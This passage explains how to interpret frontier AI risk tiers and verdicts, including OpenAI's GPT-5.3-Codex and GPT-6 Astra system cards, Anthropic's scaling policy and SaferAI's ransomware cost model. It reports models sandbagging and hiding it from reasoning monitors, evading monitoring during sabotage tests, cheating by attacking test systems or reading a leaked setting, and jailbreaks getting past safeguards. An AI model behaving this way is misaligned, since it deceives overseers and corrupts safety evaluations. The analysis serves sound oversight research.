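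Because Cohere keeps the two ratings separate, a reader can see that it considers malware a rare but serious risk, a distinction lost in NVIDIA's total. Cohere has not published definitions of the words it uses for the ratings, and its reasons for choosing them vary. It rates discrimination as highly likely because "there is a large body of research" on it, but the amount of research is only indirect evidence of how often the harm happens. It rates malware as unlikely because businesses usually control how their staff use company systems, and adds that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

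In its 11 February 2025 announcement, Cohere said it focuses on risks that are "known, measured, or observable". A company that follows this principle will have little to report about catastrophes that have never happened.

### Estimated dates for the next tier

The Code requires companies to estimate when their models will reach the next risk tier. The public frameworks of OpenAI (28 May 2026), xAI (30 June 2026) and Google DeepMind (version 3.1) don't include this estimate, though the AI Office may have one from each company. If Anthropic publishes an estimate to meet this requirement, it should be in the Frontier Compliance Framework on its trust portal.

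METR's example framework has a section for timelines to higher tiers, so developers at least have a model for presenting them. In December 2025, xAI said it might publish something related, a survey of its employees' projections of future AI capabilities.

Outsiders could check these dates more easily than most other numbers in the documents, but not if only a regulator sees the forecasts. Suppose a developer forecasts four times that its next tier is about two years away, and each time a model reaches it within nine months. Readers would have good reason to expect the fifth tier early too, and to ask whether its safeguards will be ready.

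### Common misreadings

A complete probability of harm has three parts: an event, a period and a set of conditions. An invented example is "a 0.1% chance, in the year after release and with safeguards in place, that this model contributes to an attack that kills more than 50 people". A percentage that lacks one of these parts is either incomplete or measures something else. The wordings below, also invented, resemble those in real documents:

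| Wording | Mistaken reading | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| "We maintain an answer rate below 1 in 20" | Testers measured a rate below 1 in 20 | Whether a model report gives the result |
| "Safeguards block 99% of harmful requests" | Only 1% of attackers get through | Whether the testers used jailbreaks and repeated tries |
| "Users were twice as likely to finish the task" | An attack is twice as likely | Which task it was, and how many finished it without the model |
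| "Mitigation lowers the score from 48 to 12" | Three quarters of the danger is gone | Whether anyone has measured the steps of the scale |
| "A 50% chance of reaching Tier 3 by 2028" | A 50% chance of catastrophe by 2028 | Whether the event is a new capability or a harm |
| "The company scores 57% for risk tolerance" | The company accepts a 57% risk | Whether the figure is an outside reviewer's grade |

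A number can also be out of date. xAI removed its 1-in-20 limit from its framework in June 2026, so the limit is no longer current policy. Anthropic's 2.8× limit comes from a 2025 system card written under an earlier version of its policy, so a reader would have to find the limit in a newer document before applying it to a newer model.

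## Following a risk verdict in a model report

A model report usually contains two verdicts. The capability verdict is about whether the model has reached a threshold, such as OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity. The residual-risk verdict is about whether the danger left after safeguards is small enough for the developer to release the model. A model can reach a capability threshold and still have a low enough residual risk to be released. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at its highest level for cyber capability and released it two days later.

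Developers get from test results to a release in roughly these steps:

1. They run evaluations of what the model can do.
2. They compare the scores with cut-offs chosen as signs that the model may have reached a threshold.
3. Experts weigh the scores against other evidence and give the capability verdict.
4. The developer puts safeguards in place for that level and tests them.
5. It describes the residual risk.
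6. Its leaders decide whether to release the model.

Outsiders can check the early steps best, because those produce scores. The last two depend mostly on judgment.

### How GPT-5.3-Codex became "High"

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, covers a programming model, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI reviewed past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws that attackers can use, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. It matched each skill with a test and set a "canary threshold" for each, a score that indicates possible High capability.

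| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | Solve professional-level security puzzles | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Carry out multi-step attacks on a simulated network | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three canary thresholds. The card's text doesn't give the thresholds, so a reader can't tell how narrowly it passed. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and explained in February that it lacked the necessary consistency. CVE-Bench is the test for consistency. If that test kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High, the threshold is above the older model's 87% and no higher than the newer model's 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times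 each, so the two scores differ by only about three successes in 102 attempts. The Cyber Range results show a much clearer improvement, although a scenario there counts as passed if just one of 16 trials succeeds.

OpenAI calls good results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. The tests are easier than real attacks. The simulated networks, for instance, have no defenders who might notice and interrupt the model. Earlier models had each failed at least one test, which gave OpenAI a reason to rule out High. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer use the tests to rule out High.

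OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold, but was treating the model as High because it "cannot rule out the possibility". A reader who sees only "High" in a summary table will miss that the classification is precautionary.

Some of the outside evidence suggested a weaker model. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, the security lab Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. On separate challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, it succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 80% for the older GPT-5.2 Thinking, though Irregular did not run all the models in the same software. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes High as "a conservative deployment posture" that canary thresholds may trigger. That is a fair reading of this case, so the label shows how OpenAI decided to handle the model more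 than what the model could do.

OpenAI made the verdict harder to read by mixing its terms. It treats the model as "High capability" in biology in the introduction to the February card, but as "High risk" in biology and chemistry in a later chapter. The tests measured capability in both cases, so "High risk" should not be read as OpenAI's view of the danger remaining after safeguards.

### Why OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient

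Treating the model as High meant that OpenAI had to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added an automated monitor that reads conversations, tracked suspicious accounts, and required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. The tests of the monitor found plenty of gaps:

- On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 77.8% of the risky user prompts and 88.8% of the risky answers.
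- Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks that would get past it. They found six complete ones and 14 partial ones.
- Other red-teamers spent 2,151 hours looking for material it should have blocked, and found 132 cases in which it had not.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. With up to 200 tries per request, it worked on 77.8% of a set of prohibited cyber requests.

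OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its red-teamers had found did not justify delaying the release. It acknowledged that people might discover more afterward, but considered this risk sufficiently minimized because new universal jailbreaks would be hard to find, people who used one would still face detection, and OpenAI could quickly fix any that became public.

The first reason is hard to reconcile with AISI's result, because 10 hours is not much work for a serious attacker. OpenAI itself noticed that more skilled red-teaming groups found universal jailbreaks faster. The second reason is better, because an attacker has to avoid suspicion throughout an operation. But the sessions the monitor flags trigger the closer look at an account, so a jailbreak that evades the monitor could weaken two layers of defense at once.

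OpenAI then lists the residual risks. False alarms could delay the discovery of real attackers. Attackers could split an operation into small requests that each look harmless. A malicious user could gain trusted access, which OpenAI says has "a non-zero chance" of happening. That phrase is of little use to a reader because it covers everything from one in a billion to near certainty. OpenAI concludes that the residual risk is sufficiently minimized, but it gives no probability of severe harm in the card and doesn't explain how small a risk has to be to meet that standard.

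The card also changes what High requires. OpenAI wrote that it had recently realized the Preparedness Framework was ambiguous and could give the impression that every High cyber model needs safeguards when the company uses it internally. It said it had meant to require them only if the model can also work independently for long periods, and added that it did not yet have robust tests for that ability. OpenAI published this narrower reading in the same document as the first verdict to which the rule might have applied.

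### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Six months later, OpenAI used the same phrase about a higher level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI based this conclusion on preliminary test results and expert assessments.

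In February, "cannot rule out" was the final verdict on a finished model, but in August it was a provisional verdict on Astra, which OpenAI was still developing. In response, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of it as an agent, including in training. The August post has no residual-risk verdict because OpenAI wasn't yet deciding on a release.

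The provisional verdict lasted 25 days. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced it with a definite one: "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". The reasons for the change are in that post and in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which followed on 3 September. They include four results of very different weight:

| Test | Result | How much it supports the verdict |
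|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turn known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, into working attacks | 100% | Little, because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training |
| The same task with 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge ended | Far more successes than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and two zero-days found along the way | More |
| Attack a widely used browser without human guidance | A working attack after 29 hours, and one on the official release after 12 more | Strong |
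| Attack a hardened operating system without human guidance | Full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours | Strong |

An example from OpenAI shows the problem with the first test. Astra failed to build an attack with the flaw it was given, but it recalled a different published flaw, used that instead, and received full credit.

The browser and operating system tests come closest to the definition of Critical, which a model can meet by finding and exploiting zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Human experts supervised these tests for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. The first browser attack targeted a version without some of the usual protections, so OpenAI had Astra adapt the attack to the public version.

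Two targets may not count as "many", and OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement how many systems would. Irregular's results add evidence that Astra can attack a wider range of systems. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Another evaluator could have kept the "cannot rule out" verdict on the same evidence.

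OpenAI's choice of verdict may not have affected the safeguards much, because the company had already begun preparing for a Critical model in August. The choice matters more to a reader judging Astra's capability, because "meets" means that Astra has reached the Critical level, while "cannot rule out" means only that OpenAI's evidence was not enough to exclude it.

### A precautionary verdict in the same card

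OpenAI's verdict on Astra's biological and chemical risk is precautionary, although the card first states it as firmly as the cybersecurity verdict. At the start of the chapter on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes that it "determined" that Astra reaches Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. A few paragraphs later, it concludes that the biology results mean Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", and that laboratory studies may still change this.

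OpenAI bases its High verdict in biology on four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. It calls the cut-offs "indicative thresholds" and sets them according to how well experts did.

| Test | Cut-off | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
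| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed three of the four, but one of those passes depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. On the 60-question multiple-choice test, Astra answered 38 questions correctly, and OpenAI counted another 16 as correct because the model had refused or given only a cautious partial answer. This gives an upper limit on what the model knows, which is sensible for a safety test because a dangerous model could otherwise score low just by being well trained to refuse. The nonprofit SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method, Astra would score 38 out of 44, or about 86%, and still pass.

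The choice matters a great deal when readers compare models. OpenAI warns that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, which explains most of the very large increases in its scores. Someone who took the adjusted scores at face value could mistake better safety training for a large gain in biological skill. OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests Astra passed have become too easy to be informative, and may drop them.

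OpenAI used four other tests to decide whether Astra had reached the higher Critical level in biology. In these tests, a model predicts biological results, such as how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra scored below the cut-off on all four. On the protein test, for example, its best result was 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.60. OpenAI concluded that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical".

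This verdict sounds firmer than the evidence justifies. Three of the four tests were new, and OpenAI writes of each that setting a threshold "is difficult". It set preliminary thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change both the thresholds and the methods. The tests also cover only part of the danger. OpenAI describes them as proxies for biological design, but it also lists creative ideas, laboratory work and practical organization as obstacles for an attacker.

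A score can be unreliable if the test software reveals part of the answer, as happened with one of the tests that OpenAI is retiring. The model had to pick out which proteins in each group of five would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of the model worked out that only one would bind, because the name of a setting in the software included "single_true".

OpenAI reached some verdicts without running every test. On 22 September, it added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra card and treated both as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It did not test Luna for Critical capability in biology because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test. This saves effort and is probably safe here, but it makes Luna's verdict depend on the verdict for GPT-5.6 Sol having been right.

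### The decision to release Astra

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had to consider two ways it could cause severe cyber harm. A malicious person could use it to attack critical systems, or the model could attack something without anyone asking it to. OpenAI described three disaster scenarios for the first kind: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems with multibillion-dollar consequences. These scenarios give some idea of how severe the harm could be, but OpenAI didn't state how likely they are.

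OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra's safeguards are better than those of GPT-5.3-Codex. Four private red-teaming organizations searched for jailbreaks and were told which layer of safeguards had blocked each attempt. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. But OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with attacks, and says it has dealt with them.

In the most striking comparison, Astra refused a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of the time. The gap is easy to overrate because OpenAI built the set by having other AI models search for prompts that would break its past models, so the older model was bound to do badly. To better test Astra against new attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training Astra. The result still supports a real improvement, but it can't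 show how Astra will hold up against jailbreaks designed for it.

A residual-risk verdict also applies only to a particular version of the product. OpenAI deployed Astra broadly but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities. It is releasing those in stages through Daybreak, a program for defenders, starting with a limited set of organizations. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with the normal safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack for a software flaw, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the setting for approved defenders. The risk Astra poses therefore depends on who has which setting and on how well OpenAI checks the people it approves.

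OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, made a recommendation based on a confidential report, and the company's leaders then determined that the safeguards "are sufficient for Astra's public launch". Two days earlier, OpenAI had written that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Neither that announcement nor the February card states a level of risk that would have been too high. The four documents give these verdicts:

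| Document | Capability verdict on cyber | Residual-risk verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex card, 5 February | High, as a precaution | Risk sufficiently minimized |
| Post on Astra, 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | None |
| *Path to Astra*, 1 September | Meets Critical | Safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |
| Astra card, 3 September | Meets Critical | Safeguards sufficient for public launch |

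OpenAI describes some of the remaining risks in specific terms. It admits that its monitor for unauthorized actions may miss some of them, and that harm can happen before the monitor steps in, because it runs alongside the model rather than ahead of it. For some requests from software developers, the monitor can send an alert but can't connect the requests to one another or pause the conversation automatically. These details can help a reader consider how an accident might happen, even without a figure for how often.

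A verdict may also change after release. OpenAI revised the Astra card on 9, 22 and 29 September, so anyone quoting it should note the version's date. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to update its formal Model Report for the EU if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. Its examples include a serious incident and further training that changes what the model can do.

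### Can a model hide what it can do?

Every capability verdict depends on the assumption that the model did its best on the tests. A model that deliberately underperforms (called sandbagging) could receive a lower rating than it should. To check whether it would notice sandbagging, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and the monitor detected fewer than 11% of the answers Astra deliberately got wrong. The monitor had detected nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberately wrong answers.

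OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This weakens verdicts that a model is below a threshold, such as Astra's in biology. It weakens the Critical verdict in cybersecurity less, because a model can't fake a working attack on a browser. OpenAI ran the Critical biology tests on a version of Astra trained not to refuse, which solves the problem of refusals but doesn't prevent sandbagging.

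The test shows an ability that OpenAI had to instruct Astra to use. Other results suggest that the model rarely misbehaves on its own. In one test, OpenAI gave models very difficult security problems and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding computer systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of cases and Astra never did. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the Astra card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

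These findings bear on Astra's risk level for loss of control, which the chapter on the Preparedness Framework doesn't give. That chapter rates Astra only for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also has tiers for loss of control, and one condition for Tier 2 is that the model can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its reasoning.

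Some evidence suggests that Astra meets that condition. When told to, Astra could evade monitors that saw only its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitoring while carrying out sabotage. AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could let it evade monitoring, but didn't test whether it succeeds. However, a monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every attack on the tempting target, and Astra never got past such a monitor in a test of escaping from a restricted environment. Whether Astra meets the condition depends largely on how often a model must evade detection to count as doing so "reliably".

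OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it records its assessments in a formal Model Report and also publishes details in system cards. It may therefore have assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier in the Model Report held by the AI Office.

### The missing tier above Critical

The Critical verdict raises a question under Measure 4.1 of the Code, which requires at least one risk tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of 28 May 2026 has three tiers for cyber offense, and a model reaches the highest, Tier 3, if it has either of the two abilities that define Critical. If Astra is Critical, it appears to be in Tier 3, and that version of the framework has no higher tier.

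OpenAI could meet the requirement in several ways. The public framework is a summary, so the fuller text at the AI Office may already have a fourth tier. OpenAI may also have added one in a later version, in which case the changelog should include the change. Or it could argue that Critical and Tier 3 are different verdicts, but that argument would be weak. The definitions differ only in that Tier 3 specifies a model equipped with tools, and OpenAI's description of Astra's abilities includes the condition "with the right tools and access".

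Because OpenAI has no tier above Critical, it can't forecast when a model will reach the next tier, as Measure 1.1 requires. The rating would also stop reflecting progress. If a later model could break into ten times as many systems as Astra, its cyber verdict would still be Critical, and readers would have to check the test results to see the difference.

### What supports a verdict from Anthropic

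Anthropic's verdicts are spread across its system cards and Risk Reports. In version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 2 April 2026 and has since been replaced, Anthropic wrote that Risk Reports go beyond what models can do and show how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together. The Claude Opus 5 system card gives a residual-risk verdict of "low but still not negligible" but leaves out most of the argument for it.

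Anthropic also has to judge the risk that its own AI systems will carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Version 3.1 describes how the argument for safety should develop. While the risk is barely plausible, a developer can rely mainly on the model's lack of ability. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably need some combination of the following:

- limits on what AI systems can reach inside the company, and reviews of the code they write;
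- tests showing that they can't carry out sabotage without anyone noticing;
- monitoring of what they do;
- evidence that they have no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

When Anthropic's word for the risk changes from one report to the next, readers can interpret the new word by finding which part of the argument changed. Suppose two models behave equally well in every test, but the second is much better at hiding its reasoning. The argument from lack of ability is weaker for the second model, so Anthropic would have good grounds to use a word for higher risk even though the model's behavior is no worse. The word could also change because a model misbehaved in real use, or because the company gave its models more access.

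The verdict on automated research rests on a more exact test. Under version 3.1, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Anthropic could therefore report "not reached" even after very large changes inside the company.

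Anthropic warns that by the time a model reaches that threshold, AI systems might be doing much of the research and analysis behind the risk assessment, and might be able to manipulate the evidence. The company says such assessments should meet very high standards of proof and consider the possibility that much of the key evidence is suspect.

### Finding the two verdicts elsewhere

Meta's preparedness reports should give the two verdicts separately, so readers can see how much of the reduction in risk Meta credits to its safeguards. When a Google model stays below every threshold, that one finding serves as both verdicts, so both depend entirely on how well Google tested the model's capabilities. The refusal rates in xAI's model card for Grok 4.20 are evidence only about residual risk, and can't show what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

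## Working out what a tier leaves unsaid about probability

A risk tier mostly describes how much a model can help someone. To estimate how often that help would end in disaster, a reader needs five quantities:

| Quantity | Where the evidence could come from | Does a tier cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Police and intelligence records, incident databases | Rarely |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds without the model | Past attacks, expert judgment | Only through the choice of baseline |
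| Uplift, as a multiple of that chance | Trials with volunteers, capability tests | Yes, usually in words |
| Share of assisted attempts that get past the safeguards | Red-teaming, monitoring after release | No, developers test it separately |
| Harm per success | Past disasters, scenarios | Partly, through the kind of weapon or target |

The first four give the number of successful attacks that the model adds in an average year:

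Added successes = attempts × chance without the model × (uplift − 1) × share that gets past the safeguards

The formula subtracts 1 from the uplift because some attempts would have succeeded anyway. If a model triples an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, it adds only 0.2 percentage points. The formula also assumes that people blocked by the safeguards still make their attempts without the model, with their original chance of success. Multiplying the result by the harm per success gives the expected harm that the model adds.

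Here are two models with invented numbers:

| | Model A | Model B | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 100 | 10 times |
| Chance without the model | 0.1% | 0.1% | None |
| Uplift | 3× | 10× | 4.5 times |
| Assisted attempts blocked | 90% | 50% | 5 times |
| Added successes per year | 0.002 | 0.45 | 225 times |

Model A adds about one successful attack every 500 years, while Model B adds almost one every two years. Both could be in the same tier. OpenAI's Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons, for example, requires a model to give novices "meaningful" help, which could describe either a threefold or a tenfold uplift.

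In this example, a factor of 4.5 comes from what the models can do, and the other factor of 50 comes from how many people try and how well the safeguards work. A developer that measured only uplift, even perfectly, would therefore miss most of the difference.

A model may also lead people to try who would not have tried without it. Suppose Model A doubles the number of attempts from 10 to 20 a year. With 90% of the assistance blocked, the average chance of success is 0.12%, so we should expect 0.024 successes a year, compared with 0.01 without the model. The model now adds 0.014 successes a year, seven times as many as if attempts had stayed at 10, although its uplift and safeguards haven't changed.

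The formula is useful even when a model report gives few of the inputs. A reader can try a low and a high value for each missing quantity and see which quantity changes the result most. If the result depends mainly on the number of attempts, another capability test won't narrow the estimate much.

The formula fits misuse better than loss of control, where an attempt would be a model acting against its developer's wishes. How often that happens depends on the model's tendencies and how much access people give it, so attack records are of little help in estimating it.

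### SaferAI's estimates for cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried a calculation of this kind for nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. For each type, they multiplied the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Many of the researchers work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management.

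The analysis began with a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. In one scenario, criminals use ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees, stealing their data, encrypting their systems and demanding payment.

| Input | Most likely value | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Estimated step by step |
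| Ransom per success, averaged over payers and non-payers | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Multiplying the most likely values gives about $102 million of damage a year. Changing only the number of groups could move that figure to anywhere from $10 million to $410 million.

The chance of success is low because an attack must succeed at many steps, such as breaking in, gaining more privileges and spreading through the network. Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods, and assumed that an attack fails if any required step fails. If an attack had ten required steps, each with an 80% chance of success, its overall chance would be 11%.

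The estimate of 10 groups rests on a chain of assumptions. It starts with about 700 crews that use ransomware supplied by others, of which an estimated 200 were teams of about ten people. The remaining assumptions are that 40% of these teams attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the teams still left break in through software flaws.

Readers can challenge each of these figures. The second 40%, for instance, is uncertain because the sources disagree about how often theft and encryption occur together. If the true share were 80%, the estimated damage would double to about $200 million. Readers could not make this correction if the developer had only called the risk "moderate".

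#### How AI enters the calculation

Murray and colleagues used two tests as indicators of what AI can do. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them. The researchers asked experts how each input would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. For the ransomware scenario, each expert considered ten inputs at five levels of difficulty, making 50 judgments in all. For each judgment, the expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their answers.

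This process can take weeks or months, so the researchers used human experts only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, they had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare the two methods. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

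In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all for amateur phishing. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. Murray and colleagues suggest that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But they also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages, so the decreases may be partly a product of the method.

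They ran 100,000 simulations to combine the uncertainties. These are the results for ransomware against smaller companies, with the simulated experts' answers:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that solves every task in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

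The high figure in the first row is about 200 times the low one. That gap is almost as wide as the one between Models A and B, even though this crime has many past cases to learn from. The chance of success alone ranged from 0.4% to 15%. Human experts expected much larger increases from AI, in some cases more than ten times larger, so even these ranges may be too narrow.

The earlier $102 million comes from multiplying single values, while the most likely value of $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution, so their closeness doesn't mean that AI had no effect.

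#### What these estimates leave out

The damage in this scenario comes from many small crimes that cost less than $1 million each, on average. The yearly total could exceed $1 billion without any single incident coming close to SB 53's $1 billion threshold. Murray and colleagues estimated average yearly damage, and they acknowledge that rare, extreme outcomes need separate modeling.

They also assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, which sets the share blocked by safeguards to zero. They left this factor out because determined attackers could still get around safeguards, but note that the method could include it. They didn't model new defenses either, because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

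Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The October 2025 row is also out of date, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has found previously unknown flaws and attacked hardened software without human guidance. The study is more useful for showing that people can write down such a calculation and argue about its parts.

### How readers interpret "unlikely"

A developer that can't defend a precise number could still define its words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, does this with a scale of seven terms:

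| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understand these terms as the IPCC intends. They showed people sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each term conveyed. The answers differed significantly from the official ranges, even when people could consult those ranges. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very unlikely" as more probable and "very likely" as less probable. The researchers found the same pattern in 25 groups across 24 countries and 17 languages.

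People's political ideology and views on climate change also affected their answers. Similarly, a reader who considers AI catastrophes far-fetched may take "low" to mean one in a million, while a worried reader may take it to mean one in 50.

Budescu's group found that readers came closer to the intended meanings and distinguished the terms better when the numbers were in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)". But Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the IPCC's definitions when they had the figures in front of them. Budescu told them that some people may be unable to put aside their own views about the event.

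Readers can infer even less about probability from undefined terms, such as the "very unlikely" in Google DeepMind's rule for models that can evade basic oversight. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" could mean an almost 10% chance that such a model has dangerous propensities, though Google may mean something far smaller.

The IPCC's scale would also need more terms for very low probabilities before a developer could use it for catastrophes. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both one chance in 100 and one in a million. If the event would kill a million people, the expected deaths are 10,000 in the first case and one in the second.

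### Percentage bands in Britain's risk register

Governments also have to rate disasters that rarely or never happen. Britain publishes its ratings in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the external version of its national security risk assessment. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) attaches a percentage band to each of five likelihood ratings:

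| Rating | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The bands cover two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks and five years for everything else. For example, the government rates a catastrophic pandemic from an unknown pathogen at 4, which means a 5–25% chance within five years.

Each rating refers to a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after the government excludes highly unlikely extremes. The pandemic rating is therefore the chance of an outbreak in which up to half the population falls ill, not the chance of any new disease. The government scores the impact separately. A reader gets an event, a period and a probability, which developers' tiers rarely provide together.

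According to the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes an earlier edition, officials estimate a percentage and then convert it into a score, at least for non-malicious risks. A developer may assign a tier without estimating a percentage.

Because the government states the period each rating covers, readers can convert ratings to yearly chances. A rating of 3 means roughly 0.5–2.5% a year for a cyberattack but only 0.2–1% a year for a flood. Readers can also combine ratings. If three unrelated floods each have a 1–5% chance within five years, the chance of at least one is between 3% and 14%. Readers can't do either calculation for three risks that a developer rates "moderate".

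The register includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, so the government does assign probability bands to events that depend on an enemy's decisions. But the register has no ready-made figure for AI, because the government treats AI's evolving impact as a chronic risk and assesses it by a separate method. It does consider how AI affects events such as cyberattacks. The register's lowest band covers everything below one chance in 500, so it has the same weakness as the IPCC's lowest term.

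### Using a risk limit to set a tier

A developer doesn't have to choose between tiers and probabilities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose using one to set the other. By a risk threshold they mean a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, which makes it a form of risk tolerance. Their proposal has three steps:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
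2. Map the ways in which a model's abilities could lead to harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and put the capability threshold there.

The third step is arithmetic using the formula for Models A and B. If the limit is 0.01 added successes a year, or one a century, Model A's circumstances (10 attempts a year, with 90% of assistance blocked) allow up to an 11-fold uplift. In Model B's circumstances (100 attempts a year, with 50% blocked), the risk reaches the limit at a 1.2-fold uplift. A single threshold such as "threefold uplift" would therefore be too strict for the first case and too lax for the second. The developer of Model B could instead keep the tenfold uplift and meet the limit by blocking about 99% of assisted attempts.

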